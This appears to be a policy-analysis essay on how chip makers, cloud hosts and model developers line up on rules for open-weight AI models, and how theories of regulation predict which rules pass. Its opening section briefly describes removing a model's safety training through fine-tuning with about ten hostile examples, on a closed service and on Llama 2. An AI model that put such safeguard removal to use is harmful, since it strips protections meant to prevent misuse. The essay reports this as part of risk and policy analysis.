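# Industry coalitions and the political feasibility of AI safety rules

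## The controls, the companies and the claim to be tested

AI safety rules are legal duties intended to reduce harm from AI accidents and deliberate misuse. Governments can impose them on companies that train, distribute or host AI models, and on companies that sell the machines the models run on. Many of these companies lobby, and a common view in AI policy is that their commercial interests determine which rules can pass. On that view, there is little point in drafting a proposal that the technology industry opposes.

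Rules on downloadable models are a good test of this view. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones, and anyone who downloads a model can use it for either. Chip makers, cloud companies and model developers earn money from these models in different ways, so they may not want the same rule.

### Weights, copies and local use

An AI model consists mostly of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the parameters that set a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training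 data and code. "Open source" is a narrower term that usually excludes Meta's Llama models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code.

A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If it hosts the model itself, it can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Companies that favour open release accept this, and the more than 270 signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*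 (2026) concede that the original developer cannot control released weights.

Whoever holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, and so remove its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. That model was closed, and its developer sold fine-tuning as a service, but the same attack worked on the open-weight Llama 2. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the seller of a service can then close the attacker's account. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear, because it can transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open-weight model without anyone touching the closed weights.

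Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls, from a laptop to a company's own servers. The user needs the weights, a program to load them and enough fast memory to hold them. The memory needed in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 64 gigabytes, twice what Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card holds. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, called quantisation, loses some accuracy but cuts this to 16 gigabytes, so the model fits on the card. Tools such as Ollama and LM Studio load models on consumer machines, where cloud companies cannot see them.

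Open-weight models that can run locally vary widely in size. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a small text model that needs less than 1 gigabyte of memory, little enough for a phone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The published file mixes 4-bit and 16-bit numbers and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to a user's post titled *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*. Dell lists a data-centre server for running the model. A rule that covered only personal devices or only data centres would miss one of these two models.

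Open-weight models have also trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For models that fit on one gaming card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months in 2025, but warned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to the tests. With lags this short, a capability that alarms lawmakers when it first appears in a closed model could be downloadable before most bills reach a vote.

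### Six control points

A control point is the place where a rule applies. AI models have six, from the company that trains the model to the person who uses it.

The first point of control is the developer. A rule could require a safety test or a government licence before a company such as Meta, Mistral or Alibaba publishes weights. After publication, no single decision covers every copy. The rule could also be an export control, which requires a government licence before a product, software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign country or person. Public downloads are open to foreigners, so developers would have to check who each user is, and an article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access. Rules for developers also tend to miss people who modify the model later. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more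 than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but Gomes observes that the retraining that removes safeguards takes almost no computation.

A government could also require download sites, chiefly Hugging Face and Microsoft's GitHub, to take down listed models or copies altered for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but that a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The number of models is also a problem, as Hugging Face held more than two million public ones by 2025.

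Many cloud hosts, which rent out computing power, also offer open-weight models ready to run. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms such as Together AI. A rule could make hosts liable for what they host, and a 2026 American proposal, which Lawfare discusses, would do this for Chinese models. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, so it has many of the controls that the developer gave up, but it cannot control people who run the model at home.

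The familiar rule for chip sellers, mainly Nvidia and AMD, is an export licence for advanced chips. The US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Gomes would go further and build checks into the chips so that a processor could prove what it was running. Licences and built-in checks both affect future sales much more than chips already in use, and smugglers get around the licences. Gomes cites a case in which US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about seven months.

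The operating system is the least explored of the six. A rule might require Microsoft, Apple and Google to make Windows, macOS and Android refuse any model file without an approved digital signature. Through these three companies, the rule could cover most of the world's laptops and phones. Linux would be a gap, since anyone can rebuild it without the check.

The remaining option is to regulate users, by making it an offence to run a listed model or to strip the safeguards from one. Technology companies would not implement such a law, but it would affect employers. Gomes reports a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Those tools were online services on networks the employers run, and a model on a private laptop is harder to detect.

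Gomes compares five kinds of misuse with the hardware, software, institutional and legal measures that might stop them, and finds that no single type of measure covers all five. A serious proposal will therefore often combine several types, which makes it harder to pass. Chip makers may be indifferent to a rule that covers only download sites, but every company has a reason to object to a package that includes all four types.

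### What can happen to a proposal

Political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a proposed rule, that the rule survives in recognisable form and that officials enforce it. A proposal can end in one of four ways:

- Shelved: the rule never takes legal effect, because the bill dies, the agency drops the draft or the president does not sign the order.
- Weakened: the rule takes effect without one of its main parts. Lawmakers may have turned a duty into a voluntary commitment, removed the penalty or exempted the companies that mattered most.
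- Adopted: the rule takes effect with its central duty, its targets and its penalty intact, and officials apply it.
- Reversed: the rule takes effect and then loses it, through repeal, a court ruling or a decision to stop enforcing it.

One rule can pass through several of these, so any verdict must include a date. Judging whether a rule was weakened also requires a starting point, and the first published text is the natural choice, though an imperfect one. Some sponsors ask for more than they expect to get, which makes ordinary bargaining look like defeat. Others delete a clause before publication because they foresee a fight, so the companies win something that the public record does not show.

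A rule's political feasibility is separate from whether it can work technically and whether it is wise. A legislature could ban private possession of certain model weights yet have no way to find them, while a rule that one download site could carry out in an afternoon might never get a hearing. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. A legislature could reject either judgement, and that would not show the judgement was wrong.

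### The claim in two forms

An industry coalition is a set of companies that act together for or against a rule, whatever their separate reasons. The reasons often do differ. A chip maker may defend free models because they are a complement to its chips, meaning a product that makes another product more valuable, while a start-up defends them because it cannot afford to train its own. Alignment, in this political sense, is how the affected companies line up on a rule: united for it, united against it, split or silent. (AI researchers also use the word for the technical problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend, which is unrelated.)

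The strong form of the claim is that the companies' alignment decides the outcome. A rule that the affected companies unite against ends up shelved, gutted or reversed, and a rule they unite behind passes and lasts. Public anger or a security crisis matters only if it changes what the companies want. If A is the companies' alignment and X is everything else about the case, the strong form is P(outcome | A, X) = P(outcome | A), with the probabilities close to 0 or 1 whenever the industry is united. The weak form is that alignment shifts the odds and affects what the rule contains. For the same X, P(adopted | united against, X) is lower than P(adopted | split, X), and the companies' wishes influence the exemptions, thresholds and start dates.

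A few clear counterexamples would refute the strong form. A government might adopt and enforce a rule that all the affected companies oppose, or shelve one that they all requested. Two similar proposals might also have different outcomes despite the same alignment of companies. When the industry splits, the strong form is nearly untestable unless its defenders state beforehand how much weight each side carries, because weights set after the vote could be chosen to fit any result.

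The weak form is harder to refute, because one unexpected result is compatible with alignment shifting the odds. Evidence against it would have to come from many comparable proposals that passed at the same rate whatever the companies' alignment, and whose amendments did not move towards what companies had asked for. Both tests depend on when companies took their positions, because companies sometimes endorse a rule once they see that it will pass, hoping to shape the details. Counting endorsements afterwards would wrongly treat those companies as the cause of its passage.

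Six other explanations compete with the claim, and several of them can produce the same result as company pressure. One is public opinion, whose force depends on salience, the attention that voters and the press pay to an issue. Lobbying plausibly works best when salience is low. A security scare can raise salience suddenly and push a government to act before companies have agreed on a position.

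A government may loosen a chip control as part of a bargain with Beijing, and chip makers that had lobbied for the change will look as if they won it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on the value of such trades, since Chinese developers are adapting around the hardware limits, but even a poor bargain would explain why the control was loosened.

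Courts can strike down a rule that every company had accepted. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether American law treats weights as protected speech. The same question arose about computer code in the 1990s dispute over encryption exports. Officials also have their own convictions. In 2026 some members of the US administration suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". An administration that believed in open models would refuse such limits even if no company asked it to.

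The last rival explanation is that the rules would be unenforceable. Gomes argues that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain files that people can copy across borders, and a legislator who agrees may drop a bill for that reason alone. Companies make the same argument when they lobby, so it is hard to tell whether the lobbying or the argument itself led the legislator to drop the bill.

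### How the United States makes a rule

The route a rule takes affects who can stop it. A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In practice it also needs a committee chair willing to hold a vote and leaders willing to find floor time. Opponents need to win at only one of these stages, so this route favours those who want no new law. Trade associations lobby lawmakers constantly. In December 2026, for example, the Business Software Alliance urged them to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). States pass statutes in much the same way, with a governor in the president's place, and companies that lose in a state can ask Congress to override the result.

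Agencies make rules under powers that Congress has already granted. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes written comments and issues a final text that opponents can challenge in court. This process suits companies with technical staff and lawyers, who can argue over a definition line by line. Export controls can be issued faster because the Export Control Reform Act frees the Commerce Department from the usual comment period and leaves courts little room for review. Cremean (2026) places the Act at the centre of the conflict between innovation and security in AI.

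The department can even act by letter. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for customers worldwide. With no draft to comment on, other companies had no formal chance to object and could only lobby privately, apply for licences or go to the press.

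An executive order needs only the president's signature, within the limits of existing law. Companies can influence one through personal access to the president and a small staff, which a few chief executives have and most firms lack. Orders are also the easiest kind of rule to reverse. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Under a procurement condition, a government department buys AI only from suppliers that meet a requirement, such as testing their models in a certain way. The condition binds only suppliers that want the contract. A supplier with few rivals can bargain over the terms or threaten to walk away, while a smaller one usually has to comply. Products sold outside government may still end up meeting the condition, because keeping two versions costs money. The condition is hard to apply to developers of open-weight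 models, since a department can download their models without signing a contract with them.

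## What theories of regulation predict

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about why governments regulate. On the older view, officials step in to protect the public when markets fail. Later theories start from who gains and who loses, and most of them imply that companies have an advantage. They differ on which companies have it and when, so they don't all predict the same outcome for open-weight models. A law requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing a model's weights is enough to show how they differ.

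### Which companies want the rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and an industry that wants to use this power gives a political party votes and money in return. Industries may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against rival products or prices that the government enforces. Limits on competitors are often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new long-distance airline since its creation in 1938.

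On this theory, closed developers should want the licence because it would limit competition from free models and could set conditions that they can meet easily and their rivals cannot meet at all. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot promise usage monitoring or lasting safeguards. A licence that required both would mean extra paperwork for a closed developer but could put an open developer out of business.

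Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, makes the milder claim that a rule can improve health or safety and still weaken competition (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Large drug companies, for example, can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller American banks to close or sell. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

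Stigler's theory also gives a reason to expect the licence to fail. Stigler wrote that opponents who can organise can "weaken, delay, or prevent" a law. For example, veterinarians sell mainly to livestock farmers, and states with more livestock per rural resident were slower to license vets. Open-weight models also have organised defenders in the cloud hosts that rent them out and the chip makers whose hardware runs them. So the forecast depends on whether closed developers have more political influence than these companies, which the theory cannot settle in advance. Stigler also "overclaims" in saying that industries acquire regulation as a rule, according to a ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after the paper.

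Chip makers and hosts would defend free models because a free model is a complement to what they sell. In Stigler's example, butter producers want people to eat more bread and less margarine. The same reasoning applies to chips because buyers care about the cost of the whole system. Suppose three offices would pay up to $10,000, $7,000 and $4,000 for a machine that runs AI on the premises, and the chip costs $5,000. If the model costs $3,000, the total is $8,000 and only one office buys. If the model is free, two offices buy, so the chip maker sells twice as many chips at the same price. It could raise its price to $7,000 and keep both customers.

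A cloud host gains in a similar way, since a customer who pays nothing for the model has more to spend on renting computers. A free model complements a chip maker's products but is a substitute for a closed developer's.

Closed developers buy chips too, so a chip maker gains from free models only if its new customers buy more chips than the closed developers stop buying. Some companies also invest in both closed developers and businesses that distribute free models. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists Google or its parent Alphabet as an investor in both the closed developer Anthropic and the download site Hugging Face.

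### Small groups, large publics and their allies

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few companies can defeat a much larger public. Everyone in a group benefits from a political victory, including those who did nothing to win it. In a group of millions, one person's help makes almost no difference, so most people leave the work to others. In an industry with a handful of large firms, a single firm may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

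Suppose the licence would spare 300 million people an average of $10 of harm each, or $3 billion in total. Hardly anyone would spend a day lobbying for $10, but a chip maker with $1 billion at stake would hire a team of lobbyists. Melnick, a political scientist, describes the same problem in clean-air policy, where each citizen gains a little and a few companies pay most of the cost. By this reasoning, we would expect lawmakers to reject the licence even if its total benefit is three times its cost.

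Olson argued that individual industries have an advantage on questions that matter mainly to them, but that business as a whole has as much trouble organising as any other large group. A coalition of every technology company could therefore be weaker than a few chip makers defending one product.

Congress has still passed strict clean-air laws, so the public can sometimes overcome its disadvantage. The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed for such cases by asking how a policy distributes both its costs and its benefits. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of a book that Wilson edited, describes the four kinds of politics that result. The examples in the table come from Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

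| | A few groups gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few groups pay | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| Many people pay | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

If only the public gains from the licence, it is a case of entrepreneurial politics. Such rules need a politician, official or campaigner who can rouse people who would not organise themselves, and a scandal helps. If closed developers also gain, organised interests fight over the licence, and the public may matter less.

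DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This is a serious difficulty for AI, where a company that hosts other firms' models today may sell its own next year. Wilson also denied that any single cause explains regulation. Ideas matter too, and Wilson thought officials' choices owed a good deal to what they had learned in college a decade or two earlier.

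A company can also win a favorable rule by joining people who want the same rule for moral reasons. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that social regulation lasts only when both kinds of supporter demand it.

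In a campaign for the licence, AI safety groups would be the Baptists and closed developers the bootleggers. Opponents could form a similar alliance of academics who value open research and chip makers who profit from it.

Yandle expected commercial supporters to care most about the details of a rule. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned cleaner coal. This pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups. An AI licence written by a similar alliance might require monitoring of every user, which closed developers can already do, instead of setting a safety target that developers could meet in their own way. It might also exempt models already on sale.

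Yandle's evidence is a set of well-chosen stories. In one, logging limits to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal timberland but only 320,000 acres owned by the timber company Weyerhaeuser, whose quarterly profit then rose 81% from a year earlier. The story shows that the company gained from the limits, but not that the limits depended on its support. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out another gap, the absence of voters from the 1983 article.

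### Privilege and attention

In *The new political science of corporate power*, Vogel (1987) divides political scientists into two camps. One treats business as an interest group like any other, whose power rises and falls with public opinion, the economy and the strength of its opponents. The other holds that business has a privileged position that no other group can match.

Charles Lindblom made the best-known case for privilege in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Elected governments need jobs and growth, and private companies decide whether to invest. Officials therefore avoid rules that might put investors off, even if no lobbyist has contacted them. If Lindblom was right, an official who feared losing a data centre to another country might never propose the licence, and a researcher who counted lobbying meetings would find no sign of this influence. But a permanent advantage cannot explain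 why companies defeat some rules and not others.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and finds that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention. Lawmakers depended on the managers' expertise, and few journalists followed the subject. The managers' advantage shrank when the public paid more attention. Chip makers should therefore do well in an argument over how an agency defines the "release" of a model, and less well in the month after an attack that newspapers blame on a downloaded model.

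### A worked example

In *Protection For Sale* (1992, published in a journal in 1994), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built a mathematical model of how companies and governments bargain over import tariffs. Each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute under each policy the government might choose. The government then picks the policy that maximises total contributions plus *a* times the welfare of everyone in the country. The number *a* measures how much the government cares about general welfare compared with contributions.

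Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, explain why this has a simple solution. Each group offers what a policy is worth to it, less a fixed amount that it keeps. When the government adds up the offers, the fixed amounts make no difference to its choice, so it acts as if it were maximising this score:

Score = sum of the organised groups' stakes + *a* × total welfare

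Total welfare includes the organised groups, so the government counts each dollar of theirs 1 + *a* times and everyone else's only *a* times.

The table applies the formula to the licence and to a narrower rule, such as a licence for only the largest models. The payoffs are invented and measured relative to having no rule. Firms lobby only if they have at least 2 at stake. This threshold is loosely based on work by the economist Bombardini, who adapted the model so that each firm decides whether to lobby.

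| | Broad licence | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | −8 | −2 |
| Cloud host | −3 | −1 |
| Device maker | −1 | 0 |
| Open developer | −4 | −1 |
| Closed developer | +6 | +2 |
| Public | +30 | +12 |
| Total welfare | +20 | +10 |
| Stakes of firms that lobby | −9 | 0 |
| Score when *a* = 0.2 | −5 | +2 |

The broad licence would make the country better off by 20, but it fails because its score is −9 + 0.2 × 20 = −5. The closed developer would pay up to 6 for the licence, and the government values the welfare gain at 4, so the chip maker, cloud host and open developer must together offer 10 to stop it. They can afford to, because the licence would cost them 15 in total. The licence passes only if *a* is greater than 9/20, or 0.45.

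The narrower rule does half as much good, but it passes with a score of 0 + 0.2 × 10 = +2. The cloud host and open developer no longer have enough at stake to lobby, and the stakes of the chip maker and closed developer cancel out. Without the lobbying threshold, every firm would lobby, the stakes would add up to −2, and the score would be zero.

Estimates of *a* differ by a factor of at least 250. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, studied American trade protection in 1983 and estimated that the government gave welfare 50 to 88 times the weight of contributions. If *a* is 50, the broad licence scores 991 and passes easily. Kee, Olarreaga and Silva, in *Market Access for Sale*, studied American tariff preferences for Latin American countries. Imai and colleagues report that this study found contributions counted about five times as much as welfare, an *a* of 0.2. They also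 note that the studies with high estimates never used the size of contributions to calculate the weight. Until economists agree more closely on *a*, the formula cannot be used to predict whether a real licence would pass.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, although experts disagree about how much harm open-weight models cause. It has one decision-maker, while an American bill faces several. In the example, firms cannot threaten to move their investments, and no campaign group lobbies for the public. In reality there are several chip makers, and each might hope that another will pay for the campaign. The example leaves out officials' own beliefs, the courts, foreign governments and the cost of enforcing the rule.

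### Four predictions

Despite these gaps, the theories lead to four predictions that evidence could contradict.

Under the weak form of the claim, a rule that every affected industry opposes should fail or lose its central part more often than a similar rule that divides those industries. If the licence also covered closed models, so that the closed developer lost 6 instead of gaining 6, the lobbying firms' stakes would fall to −21 and total welfare to 8. The licence would then pass only if *a* exceeded about 2.6, almost six times the earlier threshold.

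When industries are split over a rule, it should be more likely to succeed the more its commercial supporters have at stake, and its text should favor those supporters. The number of companies on each side should matter less, since one firm with a large stake can outspend several with small ones. Yandle's theory also implies that a rule backed only by safety groups will not last. Durable rules without any commercial supporter would be evidence against the theory, as would rules whose details hurt the companies that campaigned for them.

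The theory predicts that exemptions will go mainly to the opponents with the most to lose. If lawmakers halved the chip maker's loss in the example without reducing the public's gain, the score would rise from −5 to −0.2. Exempting the device maker completely would raise it only to −4.8. Amendments that mostly tightened a rule on its most powerful opponents would contradict this prediction. Small firms may also do better than their size suggests. Stigler found that American oil import quotas in 1959 equaled 11.4% of daily oil input for the smallest refiners and 3.8% for the largest.

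Finally, the companies' alignment should matter less when salience is high. In the example, public attention could raise *a*, since a government has more reason to care about voters' welfare when they are watching. If a scare moved *a* from 0.2 to 0.5, the broad licence would score +1 and pass even if no company changed its position. Once attention faded, companies should have more success in shaping definitions and start dates. If alignment predicted outcomes equally well for famous and obscure rules, Culpepper's account would not apply to AI.

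### Whether the theories can explain anything

Critics object that defenders of these theories can explain any result after the fact. If lawmakers adopt the licence, defenders can say that closed developers wanted it, and if lawmakers reject it, that chip makers were stronger. Stigler accepted that some rules burden the industries they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but held that the same theory explains them. Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "they are everywhere", a claim that weakens his theory if nobody can describe a case in which they would be absent.

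Mathematical models can have the same problem. Imai and colleagues complain that most tests of the Grossman and Helpman model check whether the results fit the model but don't compare it with a clear alternative. They describe a simulated economy in which nobody makes contributions and organised industries get an import quota whenever imports pass a set level. Data from this economy gave nearly the same results as the published studies, so those results cannot show that governments sell protection. The evidence for the model also included a study of European Union tariffs, although EU rules prohibit contributions to the tariff authorities.

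The best reply is to measure each group's stakes before the outcome is known. Stigler did something close to this with American truck weight limits. Trucks competed with railways mainly on short journeys, so railways had most reason to want low limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Farmers with trucks wanted high limits, and the public had less to fear from heavy trucks where roads were good. Stigler used 1930 figures for all three factors to explain the limits in force in 1932 and 1933, and each had an effect in the expected direction. Together they accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from chance.

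This test could have failed, so it is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. But it does not show that lobbying produced the limits. Legislators who cared about farmers and worried about road damage might have chosen similar limits without pressure from the railways.

A comparable test of the licence would start before the bill was published. Researchers would use company accounts to estimate what each firm earns from open-weight models, then record which side they expect it to take and whether they expect the bill to pass. They would also record the predictions of a rival theory, such as one in which only public attention matters. Schuck's objection would still apply, because a company's accounts describe last year's business and its managers may be lobbying for next year's. Researchers cannot fill that gap by inferring a company's stakes from its lobbying, since they would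 then be using the lobbying to predict itself.

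## What each kind of company gains or loses

Large technology companies publish detailed accounts, but hardly any report income from open-weight models separately. To estimate a company's stake, a researcher has to combine its sales figures with usage data, then guess what customers would do if a rule removed their preferred model.

Three useful test cases are the release licence, a device-level check for approved signatures on model files, and a hosting ban. The hosting ban would stop cloud companies from running open-weight models for customers but leave people free to download them. Customers would respond to each rule by switching to alternatives. A business that could no longer rent an open model might buy a server and run the model itself, which would shift its spending from the cloud company to the server maker.

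### Nvidia's customers

Nvidia dominates the AI chip business and publishes the most useful figures. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about 93% of it from data centres (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

Since May 2026 Nvidia has divided its data-centre sales by type of customer. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defines hyperscale customers as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. Nvidia puts all other data-centre customers, from regional cloud companies to factories and governments, in a category called "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise". They appear as "smaller customers" in the table, though some spend billions. Edge computing covers devices such as PCs, games consoles, robots and cars. The first three rows come from Nvidia's slides and the last from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia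 Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($bn) | Smaller customers ($bn) | Edge computing ($bn) | Smaller customers' share of data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 52% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 7.2 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 8.2 | 44% |

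Smaller customers are valuable to Nvidia because they have few alternatives. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, and can use these instead of Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May that such chips "just don't apply" to smaller customers, who want to buy complete systems rather than design their own. He said Nvidia serves these customers' data centres "almost uniquely".

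Many of these customers run open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that anyone can run downloadable weights on company clusters, regional clouds and on-site racks, whose owners have no in-house chip to use instead of Nvidia's. So open models bring Nvidia extra customers who are less able to switch suppliers.

Nvidia's sales to smaller customers still overstate its stake. The category includes cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to the closed developer Anthropic. Hyperscale companies also rent extra capacity from these providers. The category can also change. Nvidia reported $37 billion of sales to smaller customers for the quarter ending in April 2026, then cut the figure to $32.2 billion after reclassifying one company.

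A narrower measure is what ordinary businesses spend on their own AI machines. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) puts a year's sales of on-site machines at $8 billion to the car industry and another $7 billion to finance, manufacturing and health care. Together these sales were about 5% of Nvidia's $303 billion in revenue over the same twelve months. Some of these machines are used to design drugs or train self-driving cars and may never run a downloaded language model.

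### One token in four

Usage data give another way to estimate the stake. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Huang said at the CES technology show in January 2026 that one in four tokens generated came from an open model. He had a commercial reason to promote open models, and few outsiders could check a worldwide figure, since no one can count the tokens people generate on their own machines.

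Other evidence suggests that the share then rose quickly. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. Open models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and 62% on 22 August, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Enterprise AI* (2026). The August figure covers a single day, so one large customer or a free offer could have shifted it. Developers who use a gateway can also switch models more easily than most businesses, so they probably adopt cheap models sooner.

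Open models can have a large share of tokens but a small share of spending. If an open model's tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, a quarter of all tokens would bring in only 3% of the money, and 62% of tokens would bring in 14%. Closed developers care about spending, while chip makers care more about how many tokens are generated, because someone has to buy chips to generate them whether or not the model is free.

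Huang's figure allows a rough estimate of Nvidia's sales from open models. If half of Nvidia's data-centre chips run models, and an open model's tokens need as much computing as a closed model's, open models would account for an eighth of data-centre sales, or about $13.5 billion a quarter. The half is an assumption, because Nvidia does not report sales for training models separately from sales for running them.

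Nvidia would lose only part of that if a release licence removed open models from the market. If three-quarters of the users moved to closed models that also run on Nvidia chips, the loss would be $3.4 billion a quarter, or 3% of total revenue. If only half did, it would be $6.7 billion, or 6%. How many stayed with Nvidia would depend on which closed models they chose. Huang said in May that Nvidia's coverage of Anthropic had been "largely zero until just recently", so customers who switched from an open model to Anthropic's Claude before then would mostly have left Nvidia too.

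The loss might not appear for a year or more. Nvidia told investors in August that it expected supply to limit its sales at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Until supply catches up, Nvidia can sell any chip that one customer cancels to another. A licence would hurt it later, when it needed the smaller customers. Even so, 3% of revenue is more than $13 billion a year, which would justify a very large lobbying budget.

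### Where the open models come from

On its August call, Nvidia named eight families of leading open models, five of which Chinese companies make: Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The other three are Nvidia's own Nemotron and the models from Mistral and the American start-up TML. Open models "now come mainly from China", according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A restriction on Chinese models alone could therefore remove many of the best free models.

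Nvidia is building substitute models. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights and scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of model ability. Moonshot AI's older Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 500 Nvidia models on Hugging Face. Some are for specialised work, such as the Alpamayo models for self-driving cars that Nvidia (2026) introduced at CES. AsiaAI.FYI reports a $7 billion Nvidia investment in Poolside and interprets the company's support for open models as a way to keep customers on its chips.

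In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that it would stay open to every model builder and every brand of chip. When the sale closes, any rule requiring download sites to remove models will apply to a subsidiary of the largest chip maker.

### Local chips, PCs and servers

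A device-level check would threaten much less of Nvidia's revenue. Edge computing brought in 7% of its sales in the October quarter, and most of that had nothing to do with language models. Our World in Data (2026) compared Nvidia's old and new reporting categories and found that edge computing is the sum of the former lines for gaming, professional graphics, cars and sales to other manufacturers. If people running models locally accounted for a third of edge computing sales, which is probably generous, they would account for 2.4% of Nvidia's revenue.

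Nvidia expects this market to grow. Verdict describes a partnership with Microsoft that covers Windows PCs built around the RTX Spark chip, a desktop machine called DGX Station for Windows, and software tuned for open models including DeepSeek, Qwen and Google's Gemma. Under a signature rule, Windows would have to refuse any of those models that were not approved. Demand for workstations was already strong in the quarter ending April 2026, while sales to consumers fell slightly because memory had become more expensive.

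AMD and Intel depend more on personal computers. In 2025 Intel earned about three-fifths of its revenue from PC chips, and AMD earned about two-fifths of its revenue from chips for PCs, graphics cards and games consoles. Both would lose far less than those shares, since most people don't buy a PC to run a language model. The losses would probably come from expensive machines with a lot of memory, which appeal to buyers who do want to run models locally.

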